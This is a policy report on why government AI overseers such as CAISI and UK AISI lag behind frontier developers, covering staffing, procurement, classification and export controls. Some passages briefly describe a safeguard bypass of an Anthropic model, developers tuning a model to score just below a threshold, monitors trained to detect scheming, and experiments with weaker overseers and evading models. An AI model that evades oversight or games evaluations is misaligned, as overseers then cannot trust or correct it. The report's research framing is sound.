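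Fall left in the same week that OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. In August, Representative Ro Khanna wrote to the Commerce Secretary that it was dangerous to leave the post empty at such a time. His letter cites reports that a nomination was still several weeks away (Democrats on the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, 2026). In early November CAISI still had no permanent head, and the post had been vacant for longer than Fall had held it.

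It is unclear how much this has delayed CAISI's work. Two people familiar with the centre told Transformer in the summer that it was still testing models and doing research as before. But somebody has to negotiate access with the companies. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic during the dispute over its models in June, and Raman has to do that job while running all of NIST. Burns's removal may also discourage applicants from frontier companies, who are among the few people with direct experience of the newest models.

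In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) summarised a report in The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. They would report to Kratsios and to Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. A White House official cited coordination problems with the Commerce Department and said CAISI's leaders needed to be closer to the people making decisions about AI. Reuters could not immediately get a comment from the White House or the department.

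This reasoning has some merit. CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's newest model only days before the government restricted access to it in June, but Transformer found that the results had little influence on the decision. The president's advisers might listen more to officials who work beside them, and some people told ABC News that the change could also bring CAISI more money. But critics fear that the White House could change or suppress findings that the industry dislikes. If the three officials stop supervising tests, a small technical team would also lose much of its senior management while it has no permanent director.

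### Evidence that governments can hire well

CAISI has a better reputation than its budget would suggest. Transformer writes that its technical staff are widely regarded as among the strongest in Washington. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead work on model alignment at OpenAI and could presumably earn far more in industry. Such people evidently consider more than pay, but a few well-known appointments don't show that CAISI could fill 34 posts, let alone 185.

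A small team can also work quickly when it has access to the model. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released Kimi K3 in July 2026, and CAISI and UK AISI published a preliminary assessment of its hacking abilities later that month. They found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out offensive cyber operations. The two bodies shared the work, which probably made it easier for CAISI to contribute despite its small size.

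UK AISI is the best evidence that a government can recruit good technical staff in larger numbers. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. UK AISI has also had an interim director, a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's signals-intelligence agency, whom it appointed in September 2025. It continued to find vulnerabilities in American companies' newest models. It had a much larger staff to do the work, and ministers and other agencies used the results.

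## Procurement, classification and security clearance

A US agency that has the money and staff to use a new model still has to buy it under federal rules and approve it for its own networks. This can take a day if the agency already uses an approved product from the same developer, but new suppliers have often waited years. A model that is easy to get in the cloud may also be unavailable on classified networks.

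### From public release to an official's desk

The agency first needs a contract. Since April 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for the whole government, has offered agencies temporary discounts on technology through its OneGov programme. In September 2026 GSA announced new terms with OpenAI that halve the price of tokens and require no minimum order. OpenAI says the deal runs until the end of 2028 and that every verified government body can get Daybreak Blue, a model for finding vulnerabilities.

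At half price, the roughly $1 million that CAISI might have for computing would let about three people use AI as heavily as OpenAI's median researcher, instead of one or two. Deals with other developers were less settled. Robles (2026) reported in *GSA unveils new, token-based OneGov discount with OpenAI* that the agreements for Anthropic's models and Google's Gemini were due to expire at the end of September.

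The service also needs security approval. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which GSA runs, checks whether cloud services protect government data well enough. Its traditional levels (low, moderate and high) reflect how much harm a breach could do. The moderate level covers controlled but unclassified information. New rules replace these levels with Classes B, C and D, and add an entry-level Class A.

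After FedRAMP approves a service, each agency still decides whether to use it. An agency official must first accept the risk of running the service with the agency's own data, a decision called an authority to operate. The official can reuse FedRAMP's evidence, as agencies did for 350 new authorities in fiscal 2025. When ChatGPT Enterprise received approval at the moderate level in April 2026, OpenAI (2026) noted that its use remained subject to each agency's policies and decisions.

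Most of the earlier durations in the table come from FedRAMP (2025), which describes the program's own delays. The estimate of 4 to 12 months for a major change comes from the Business Software Alliance, a trade group that FedRAMP quotes. The figures for GPT-5.6 come from Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* (2026).

| Step | Earlier duration | Recent duration |
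|---|---|---|
| Whole FedRAMP process for a new supplier | 2 to 3 years, if an agency agreed to sponsor it | 8 months for OpenAI, from the day AI services got priority |
| FedRAMP's final review | More than a year, sometimes nearly two | Under 30 days |
| Major change to an approved service | 4 to 12 months | 1 day for GPT-5.6 |
| Roll-out to an agency's staff | Varies by agency | 2 to 3 weeks for GPT-5.6 at the health department |

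Official claims about faster approval can be misleading because they cover only the last part of the process. In August 2025 GSA (2025) announced that authorisations took about five weeks, down from more than a year. Shortly before, FedRAMP (2025) had given almost the same figure for the time it typically took to review applications in its queue. A supplier does much of the work before it joins that queue, so the five weeks can't be compared with the earlier two to three years.

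### Attempts to speed up approval

The main attempt to shorten the whole process is FedRAMP 20x, which GSA announced in March 2025. It replaces much of the written description of a service's security with indicators that software can check. That August, GSA (2025) prioritized AI chat services that could meet the pilot's requirements within two months of qualifying. OpenAI was approved eight months after the announcement, though it is unclear when the company qualified.

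FedRAMP planned to open the new route to all suppliers by the end of March 2026 but did not open it until the summer. *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification* (Will, 2026) reported that around the end of October the AI search company Perplexity became the first to earn a Class C certificate under the full new rules. Class C is the nearest equivalent of moderate. Nearly 100 other products had started the process, including some of Anthropic's. No product had a Class D certificate, the equivalent of high, so an agency that needs that level must rely on services that came through the older route.

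The change in how FedRAMP treats updates matters more to anyone who needs the newest model. Suppliers used to need permission for each significant change, and a few overworked security teams could delay a new feature for the whole government. Now suppliers can notify their customers and go ahead. OpenAI said in April that it would add features this way, which is probably how GPT-5.6 reached federal customers the day after its public release on 9 July. The long wait now mainly affects suppliers that don't yet have an approved product.

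An oversight body has good reason to get products from several developers approved before it needs them. A second company's model would be a useful check on errors like those METR found in GPT-5.6 Sol's analysis, but an agency that had approved only OpenAI's products might have to wait months to use one.

Faster approval has risks. FedRAMP cleared its backlog partly by giving agencies the information to judge risks for themselves instead of trying to eliminate all risk. This works only if the agencies have competent staff. Dudley (2026), in *The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI*, points out that suppliers pay the supposedly independent assessors who examine them, and that the FedRAMP office was an early target of DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team. FedRAMP entered fiscal 2026 with nearly ten unfilled posts. A weak review would be especially harmful for an oversight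 body, which may need to enter details of unpatched vulnerabilities or a developer's trade secrets into the tool.

Britain has no direct equivalent of FedRAMP. Suppliers on G-Cloud, the British government's catalogue of cloud services, describe how they meet a set of national security principles, and each department decides whether the service is secure enough for its data. New models don't have to wait in a central queue, but a supplier's description of its own security is weaker evidence than a FedRAMP review, and a small department may not have the staff to check it.

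### The agencies that wanted Mythos

Contracts and security approval don't help an agency if policy forbids a model or if nobody knows what the policy is. Agencies had this problem with Mythos Preview in spring 2026, after the presidential directive against using Anthropic's products.

In mid-April, the federal chief information officer told agencies that the administration was discussing safeguards for possibly releasing a modified version of Anthropic's Mythos model. The Office of Management and Budget then clarified that it planned no policy change to give agencies access, according to Nextgov/FCW's *OMB’s examination of Mythos is ‘not giving access to anything to agencies’* (2026). Two weeks later, Axios reported that the White House was drafting guidance to let agencies get around Anthropic's designation as a supply-chain risk and adopt its new models, including Mythos.

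In June many agencies were still waiting, according to Washington Technology's *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption* (2026), which draws on five anonymous people familiar with the matter. Agencies' chief information officers wanted to find flaws in their networks before attackers did. Some were mainly concerned that they didn't have Mythos, and others that they had no direction on how to use it.

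They blamed the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates cybersecurity policy in the White House. One source described a "general prohibition" on further dealings with Anthropic and said private companies were using models that agencies could not. Another said nobody had briefed them on Mythos. Anthropic held its own briefings for chief information officers in early May, so some agencies learned about the model from its vendor.

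This account is mostly one-sided because the cyber office did not respond to a request for comment. One of the five sources was more sympathetic to the office and said it had lobbied for wider access in some cases. The same person warned that staff would still have to confirm each flaw Mythos reported and decide what to do about it. Several chief information officers had decided not to wait and were working with industry to patch known flaws faster.

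*CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that CISA received the full model around 10 June but still had no clear White House guidance a week later. An agency in that position no longer lags in access for testing, but it still lags in working use until it knows what its staff may do with the model.

### Why a cloud model may be missing from classified systems

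Staff on a classified network can't log in to a developer's public website, because the network is separate from the internet. Someone has to install each new version of the model on approved computers inside the network, and those computers have to be powerful enough to run it.

Even unclassified government data centres may offer fewer models. Amazon's GovCloud, a separate part of its cloud for government customers, received two GPT-5.6 models on 24 August 2026, 46 days after their public release. AWS's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna now available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) does not mention Sol, the strongest of the three GPT-5.6 models. It describes Terra, the better of the other two, as performing on par with GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had released in April. Agencies could use Sol through ChatGPT Enterprise, but not necessarily in software they had built inside GovCloud.

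A more basic problem is that classified networks are short of computing power. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (Mahmood, 2026), a brief for the America First Policy Institute, reports that the vast majority of AI computing capacity is in commercial data centres with no security accreditation. In 2025 US Central Command, which directs American military operations in the Middle East, obtained 28 Nvidia H100 chips because it was so short of classified computing power. Its chief data officer knew of nobody else in the Defense Department with as much computing power on classified networks.

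An H100 typically has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 28 of them hold about 2.2 terabytes. Developers don't usually publish the size of their frontier models, but a hypothetical model with two trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would need two terabytes for its weights alone. The whole purchase could hold one copy of that model, with little memory left for the documents staff wanted it to process. In the same year, commercial operators built data centres with tens or hundreds of thousands of these chips.

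The example is more than a year old and concerns a single command. The intelligence agencies had Mythos by June 2026, so the shortage of classified chips evidently didn't keep it from the agencies with the highest priority. It isn't public, though, whether they ran it on classified networks. CAISI is a small civilian unit and would presumably have a weaker claim on those chips than a military command or the NSA.

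Mahmood also blames purchasing rules. The Pentagon has to assign its spending to separate categories for research, procurement and maintenance, a system that officials call the "color of money". AI services involve all three, because suppliers keep developing them while customers use them. Purchases have stalled for months, or fallen through, because they seemed to need money from all three categories. Since 2019 a pilot scheme has let the Pentagon use small amounts of research money to buy and maintain software as well.

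Many procurement officials also know little about AI. A government AI training programme had fewer than 15,000 registrations in 2024, while the Pentagon alone has 186,000 procurement staff. Some agencies have delayed or abandoned AI agents because they lack authoritative guidance on running them securely. An oversight body with thousands of long transcripts to read would need such agents.

Under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's AI strategy memo of January 2026, a primary criterion for future Pentagon purchases is whether the department can deploy a supplier's latest models within 30 days of public release, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). The memo also calls for a "wartime approach" to obstacles such as authorities to operate. Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD’s AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026) notes that this was the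 department's third such strategy in about four years. The memo, issued by the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Defense Department, orders military branches to deliver catalogues of their data at every classification level, which a memorandum of May 2021 had already required.

The 30 days run from public release, so the rule doesn't shorten the time when only a developer's staff have the model. For Mythos Preview, the 30 days would never have started. Even public products were slow to arrive. Five months after the memo, ChatGPT was still not on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform, although Kelley and Konkel (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in ‘early July’* that it was coming.

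The president's June memorandum on AI in national security again called for faster adoption. It ordered the Pentagon to review its procurement processes so that it can bring in advanced models from several suppliers more quickly, according to Rocco in *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*.

### A standard that only cleared people can see

Classification also keeps overseers from comparing their work. Because the benchmark and threshold under Executive Order 14409 are classified, METR can test how well a model finds vulnerabilities but can't tell whether the model would count as a covered frontier model. Neither can UK AISI or the EU AI Office, unless the US government shares the standard with them. Two overseers could reach opposite conclusions about the same model because they used different thresholds, and the one without clearance would not know why.

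Private auditors need an agency or approved contractor to sponsor them for clearance. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which carries out most of the government's background investigations, reported average times of about eight months for top-secret clearances in 2024 and early 2025. A 2004 law set a target of 60 days for most cases. If the benchmark is top secret, an auditor who applied on the day of the order, 2 June 2026, could expect a decision in about February 2027. Interim clearances can shorten the wait, but they don't always give access to the most sensitive material.

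Foreign citizens normally can't hold a US clearance. This affects developers as well as their overseers, since Mahmood writes that most of the developers' staff are foreign nationals. Many of the engineers who built a model may therefore be unable to see the standard the government uses to judge it. The NSA's director decides when to share the assessments with developers and researchers, as Budd (2026) notes in a letter to the White House.

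The barrier is lower inside the US government. CAISI's agreements with developers allow classified testing, and NIST (2026) adds that evaluators from other agencies regularly give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security. But an agency employee without the right clearance faces the same barrier as an outsider, and CAISI's new technical staff would need clearance before they could help with this work.

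### The halt to CAISI's publications

Until June 2026, outsiders could read some of CAISI's evaluations. CAISI published its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, on 1 May, and an earlier report described serious security weaknesses in DeepSeek's models. The administration ordered the pause in early June, during a White House fight over who should review the most powerful models and how much of the work the public should see, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

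Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected in his 26 June letter to the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser. He argued that open findings help other researchers and improve AI testing, and that CAISI's reports on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe products. He wanted the NSA and CAISI to work together and asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible".

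CAISI has published at least one assessment since then, of Kimi K3 in July. Kimi K3 is Chinese, so CAISI may have made this exception because the administration wants to expose foreign competitors' weaknesses. By November CAISI was no longer publishing its research, so the public has lost an independent government view of the American models that matter most for this lag.

The case for secrecy is reasonable. Attackers can learn from a detailed evaluation which model is worth stealing and which safeguards are weak. Hacking tests may contain flaws that nobody has fixed yet. If developers knew the exact benchmark and threshold, they could train a model to score just below it. Budd accepts part of this case, and mentions the risk that foreign states could steal the technology or attack American systems by feeding models malicious instructions or corrupted data.

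These dangers don't justify withholding everything. CAISI could report that a model had crossed a threshold without publishing the test questions, or describe a weakness only after the developer had fixed it. The pause covers public reports whether or not they contain such details.

Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to catch. METR was able to read and criticise Anthropic's February risk report, but no auditor without clearance can do the same for the NSA's standard. Outsiders could not tell if its threshold was too high, which would let a dangerous model through without a review, or too low, which would waste the time of the few cleared testers.

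In an article for the Federation of American Scientists, Liu suggests a way to check the standard without making it public. Research centres that work mainly for the government, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, could assess it, and cleared agencies would make the final decision. The centres already have secure facilities and defence contracts, and they don't depend on AI developers for money. Liu concedes that another assessor would add time and cost to a review that lasts at most 30 days.

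## How access already granted is lost

An agency can lose access to a frontier model it already has. In June 2026, parts of the NSA lost access to Anthropic's newest model, as did companies that were using it to find flaws in their own software. In September, the White House asked developers to keep new models from UK AISI until American agencies had tested them. The organisations that lost access had neither caused the problem nor taken part in the decision.

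### Mythos 5 at the NSA

The NSA's position was already awkward because its parent department was in a dispute with Anthropic. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the company had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. In late February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that Anthropic permit "all lawful uses". It did not, and the supply-chain designation and the presidential directive against its products followed. The Pentagon had no ready replacement on its classified systems. Anthropic was the only company that had supplied AI for them, according to *A Guide to the Pentagon’s Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (Metz, 2026).

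The NSA used Mythos Preview in April despite the dispute. In early June, Ferreira (2026) relayed a report that about half a dozen Anthropic engineers were working inside the agency (*NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*).

An order from the Commerce Department interrupted the NSA's work. On 12 June the department put export controls on Mythos 5 and its sister model Fable 5, and Anthropic withdrew both. Some NSA analysts learned on 19 June that they would lose Mythos 5, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026), which relies on two anonymous sources. It is unclear why they heard a week after Anthropic had switched the model off.

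The NSA's red teams, which attack its own networks to find weaknesses, also lost Mythos, a US official told The Economist's defence editor. The official said this was because their authority to use it came through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for giving the model to selected defenders. But one of Defense One's sources thought the NSA might still be able to use earlier versions under older arrangements. If so, those analysts went back to a model about two months older rather than losing this kind of tool altogether.

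The order targeted foreign nationals, who normally can't work at the NSA. NSA analysts seem to have lost access to the model only because Anthropic could not cut off foreign nationals without cutting off everyone.

### The export controls of 12 June

Anthropic had released the two models on 9 June. They share the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 has fewer and went only to a few Glasswing partners. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, getting it to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code to exploit one of them. Amazon told the government. The administration thought Anthropic had not responded seriously, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

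A US government order barred all foreign nationals, including those on Anthropic's own staff, from using two of the company's models. It reached Anthropic at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon and took effect at once. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) complains that the order gave no details of the security concern. Because the company could not check its users' nationality in real time, it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

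Earlier practice gave customers no reason to expect this. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, explains that the department had never treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The department had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting foreigners use software over the internet, without giving them the software, was not an export. A bill pending in Congress would give the department power over such remote use, which suggests that some legislators thought it lacked that power. One customer with staff in Canada sued to have the order struck down.

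Defenders complained immediately. More than a hundred technology and security executives wrote to the administration that it had taken the best models away from defenders. By mid-June, Mythos had found 23,019 issues in software, 6,202 of them of high or critical severity, according to InfoQ (2026). In Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026), Camille Stewart Gloster, a former deputy national cyber director, said companies had only a short time to strengthen their systems before attackers learned to fully use frontier AI, and the suspension used up part of that time.

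Access came back in stages. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick exempted a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees from the controls on Mythos 5. According to *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026), the list included more than 100 American institutions, some of them government agencies. It isn't clear whether the NSA was on it. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic was still negotiating access for Glasswing partners not on the list, including those abroad.

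CAISI seems to have kept its testing access throughout. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) mentions that CAISI's researchers tested both the old safeguards and the new ones the company developed during the suspension. UK AISI had also tested Fable 5's safeguards before its launch, but most of its staff are not US nationals, so the order would have shut them out.

The government kept some of its new influence after the controls ended. In July, CNBC reported that officials would now have to approve the lists of partners for Anthropic's and OpenAI's cyber models, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*. A White House official denied that the government approves releases and said participation was voluntary.

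### The request about UK AISI

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September to vetted partners only, as Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported. All the partners were American organisations, and UK AISI did not get the model.

The reason, Politico's Sophia Cai and Joseph Bambridge reported on 24 September, was that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A senior administration official told Politico that the aim was to secure American systems before partners received the models, and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. The policy can't have been applied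 strictly in June, when UK AISI was testing Fable 5 in the weeks before its launch, though American testers may have seen that model first.

Even a request to wait can lengthen the lag considerably. CAISI had Claude Opus 4.5 for a week and UK AISI had it for eight days. If the two test at the same time, both can finish in eight days, but if UK AISI has to wait for CAISI, testing takes 15 days. If the American review took the full 30 days, UK AISI would start a month late. A developer unwilling to delay its release would then have to release the model without the British results.

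On 11 October The Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision after lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) adds that the change covered unreleased models from Google DeepMind as well as from OpenAI and Anthropic. The evidence for the reversal is weaker than for the original request. The Reuters report *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) cites only The Telegraph for the reversal, and neither the companies nor the administration immediately replied to Reuters. The date when UK AISI received Mythos 5.1 is also not public.

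### Why nobody could insist on keeping the model

Only Anthropic could supply Mythos 5, so when it switched the model off, users had no other source. Cloud customers do not have their own copy of the model. Most equipment a government buys, by contrast, keeps working during a dispute with the manufacturer.

The users also had no right that would have preserved their access. The NSA's contract, whatever its terms, could not require Anthropic to break an export order. UK AISI had even less to rely on, because its testing depends on voluntary agreements. Anthropic called for a durable process that would give defenders certainty about access, and said the rules should be in regulation that applies to every frontier developer.

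In each case, officials with other concerns made the decision. The Commerce Department was worried about foreigners misusing Fable 5. Its order took a tool away from the agency that Executive Order 14409 had given a central role in frontier-model reviews ten days earlier. Britain could lobby Washington about UK AISI, but it could not overrule the National Cyber Director.

A legal right to demand access from the developer would solve only part of this problem. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI, contrasts the American arrangements with the EU AI Office's published powers. Those powers bind the developer but not the US government. If Washington forbade a company to let foreigners use a model and the AI Office demanded access, the company would have to break one law or the other. The Commission could fine the company for refusing, but the AI Office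 would still have no model to test.

### European rules and American security policy

Europeans sometimes get frontier models late because of their own laws, so it matters how much of the delay the US government causes. The best data are in *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a study by the AI policy research organisation GovAI. It covers 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026.

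| | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Releases delayed or withheld, compared with the US | 11% | 7% |
| Meta's releases delayed or withheld | About 26% | About 15% |
| Longest wait for the model that led a general capability index | 71 days, for the web version of Claude 3 Opus | None |

The study found 68 cases of delay or non-release and tentatively attributed 56 of them mainly to regulation. Data protection law was the main obstacle, especially where companies had trained models on personal data. Nine cases had other main causes, such as a shortage of computing power or missing language support. The study inferred the causes from public sources, so the exact split is uncertain, but regulation would remain the leading cause even if a dozen cases were misjudged.

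Delays became rarer over time. In the first five months of 2026, the companies did not delay or withhold any publicly released model in the EU or the UK, though several models, including Mythos, went only to selected organisations. The study suggests that American security policy may now be the greater barrier. This is a judgement about recent events rather than a result from the data, which end just before the June order.

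A company that is unsure about European privacy law holds back a product it has not yet offered there, and the delay can be partial. Developers could use Claude 3 Opus through its programming interface from the first day, even though the web version was late. The June order, by contrast, took away models that people were already using, and did so within hours. The EU and Britain can clarify or change their own data rules, as they have partly done, but they have no control over an American export order.

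The AI Act could still cause delays. The study found no strong evidence that it had done so, but the study period ended before the Commission could enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models.

### Whether the restrictions were justified

A government may have good reason to restrict a model that can break into computer systems. Anthropic says Mythos 5 can find and exploit vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Mayer Brown finds a factual basis for the fear that foreign military intelligence services would want the model, but calls a worldwide restriction on every foreign person unprecedented. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, accused Anthropic of releasing Fable 5 recklessly.

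The evidence about the bypass favours Anthropic, though most of it comes from the company. In Anthropic's tests, several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities that Amazon reported Fable 5 had found, and every model tested could write the same exploit. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new filter that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. It says that CAISI considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

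Even if the bypass had been serious, it would have been a reason to withdraw Fable 5, not Mythos 5. Mythos 5 already had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic had chosen its users because it trusted them with it. The exemption of 26 June let approved organisations use Mythos 5 while the controls stayed in place for others. If the department had attached a list of approved organisations to its first order, American defenders could have kept the model throughout.

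To get the controls lifted, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks proactively, help develop standards and report malicious activity, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. The company also promised officials more early access, help from its technical staff during tests, and significant computing power for government testing and research, which CAISI badly needs. But an anonymous lawyer told Bloomberg Government that, after this episode, other developers might see little point in cooperating with a government that could act against them based on its own faulty tests.

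It is also true that the interruptions were short:

| Who lost access | Model | Lost | Restored | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American organisations on the approved list | Mythos 5 | 12 June | From 26 June | At least 14 days |
| Glasswing partners not on the list | Mythos 5 | 12 June | Still waiting on 30 June | More than 18 days |
| General customers | Fable 5 | 12 June | 1 July | 19 days |
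| UK AISI | Mythos 5.1 | Not included in the release of 1 September | Reportedly allowed from about 11 October | About 40 days or more |

Mythos 5 was the newest model of its line for only 84 days before Mythos 5.1 replaced it, and the 14-day suspension equalled a sixth of that time. Outside testers often have a model for a week or less, so an interruption of this length could take up their entire testing period. Nobody knew on 12 June how long the suspension would last, so an agency deciding whether to build its work around a model also has to consider how long a future interruption could be.

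### Whether another supplier would have filled the gap

An agency with two suppliers is safer than an agency with one. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026) reported that in April OpenAI was already offering GPT-5.4-Cyber in tiers, and that OpenAI and Anthropic were both working to get their models to federal agencies. An agency with an approved OpenAI product could have moved its work to GPT-5.5 on the evening of 12 June. It might have lost little on routine searches, since GPT-5.5 found the same flaws in Anthropic's comparison.

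That comparison covered only the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, which Anthropic considered minor. The gap was probably larger on harder work. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Mythos 5 had top scores in cybersecurity and agentic coding. A red team that switched to GPT-5.5 would also have had to adapt its tools and learn the new model's weaknesses, which could easily take much of a two-week interruption. Open-weight models, which no supplier can switch off, were another fallback, but they were less capable.

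GPT-5.6 would have been a better replacement, but the White House had asked OpenAI to limit it to approved partners at first. Axios called this the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. A small group got GPT-5.6 on 26 June, the day Mythos 5 began to return. Most organisations got GPT-5.6 only after Fable 5 was back. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reports that Sacks, who had criticised Anthropic two weeks earlier, warned that limiting access to the best American models would undercut the president's strategy.

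A second supplier protects an agency best against trouble with one company, such as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in February. It helps much less if the US government restricts several developers at once, as it did in late June and again in September. An agency could reduce that risk only by using models that the US government does not control, which for now are mostly weaker, or by getting an exemption in advance.

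Regulators can't test a model without access to that model. UK AISI could not have learned whether Mythos 5.1 was dangerous by evaluating publicly available models in September.

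## What a weaker AI tool costs an overseer

An oversight body that can't get the newest model for its own work usually has an older one, and how much it loses depends on the job. The strength of the tool matters greatly for reading thousands of agent logs and for finding software flaws before attackers do. Checking a developer's technical claims depends on it only partly, and stopping a release takes legal authority more than AI. Estimating the loss first requires knowing how much ability a delay of some months represents.

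### From months to index points

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines the results of nearly 40 benchmarks into a single score for each model. According to its *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a model scores highly if it does well on hard benchmarks, and a benchmark counts as hard if capable models do badly on it. A statistical procedure estimates model capability and benchmark difficulty together, so the index can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmarks. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150.

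Epoch AI found that from January to late May 2026, the best open-weight models were on average four months and 8 points behind the best closed models, which run only on the developer's or its partners' servers. Eight points is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. At that rate of 2 points a month, a three-month lag would leave an overseer 6 points behind. If progress were three times as fast, the same lag would leave the overseer 18 points behind, more than twice the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

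But 2 points a month is probably too high, because Epoch AI measures the months and the points differently. The 8 points are a simple difference between scores. To measure the lag in months, Epoch AI counts an open model as having caught up with an earlier closed one as soon as its score is not clearly lower, which makes the lag look shorter. If the open model's score has to be strictly higher, the lag is six months and the rate falls to 1.3 points a month. That is close to the long-run trend Epoch AI finds in the top score, which has risen by 14 points a year, or about 1.2 a month, since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024.

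| Lag | At 14 points a year | At 2 points a month | At three times 14 points a year | At three times 2 points a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 | 2 | 3.5 | 6 |
| 3 months | 3.5 | 6 | 10.5 | 18 |
| 6 months | 7 | 12 | 21 | 36 |

Even at the lower rate, a tripling of progress would make a three-month lag worth slightly more than the step from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5.

These figures are only a rough guide. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, where the size of each step depends on the assumptions behind the scale. A 5-point gain at the top may not be the same improvement as a 5-point gain lower down. A general score can also hide weaknesses in the skill an overseer needs. GPT-5.6 Sol made errors in METR's investigation at OpenAI even though it was within 1.5 points of the highest-scoring public model at the time.

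### A body limited to open-weight models

Secrecy rules, or fear that a supplier will cut off its access, might lead an agency to use only open-weight models on its own computers. By Epoch AI's figures, its tools in early 2026 would have been four to six months behind the best public models. The average gap is 8 points (90% confidence interval 7 to 11).

The gap also changes with each release. In late April, Moonshot AI's open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 151.0, almost 11 points below GPT-5.5 Pro's 161.7. In July, an agency able to run Moonshot's Kimi K3 itself would have had a model 5 points behind Anthropic's Fable 5.

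Epoch AI thinks its estimate may be too low, partly because open models tend to do worse on tests whose questions are private. *How far behind are open models?* measures how long open models took to match the scores of closed models on 17 benchmarks. The delay is 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on private ones, and it has grown since January 2025. A likely reason for the longer delay on private benchmarks is that developers of open models tune them more closely to the public ones. The private figure could be somewhat too high, since testers often run open models through outside hosting companies whose versions may work less well, and some developers of closed models have had access to supposedly private questions.

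Neither comparison includes models that only a developer's staff can use. If those are another two months ahead, the agency would be 6 to 12 months behind the people it oversees.

An agency with a weaker AI tool could make up some of the shortfall by training a model for one job. *Training Deliberative Monitors for Black-Box Scheming Detection* reports that an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters, trained to detect scheming, did so better than Gemini 2.5 Pro and several small closed models. None of the models it beat was a leading model in 2026, but an agency that mainly reads logs may get more from a specialised model than the model's general benchmark scores suggest.

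### Experiments with weaker overseers

Researchers have measured how well weaker models supervise stronger ones. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, had language models play four games in which one side tries to defeat oversight and the other tries to prevent this. Each model got separate ratings as an overseer and as an evader, on the Elo scale that chess uses. If the overseer's rating is G and the evader's is H, the overseer's chance of winning is:

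p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

An overseer rated 400 points lower than its opponent wins one game in eleven. The researchers then compared these ratings with each model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. For each game, this gave one line showing how overseers improve as models become more capable, and another showing the same for evaders.

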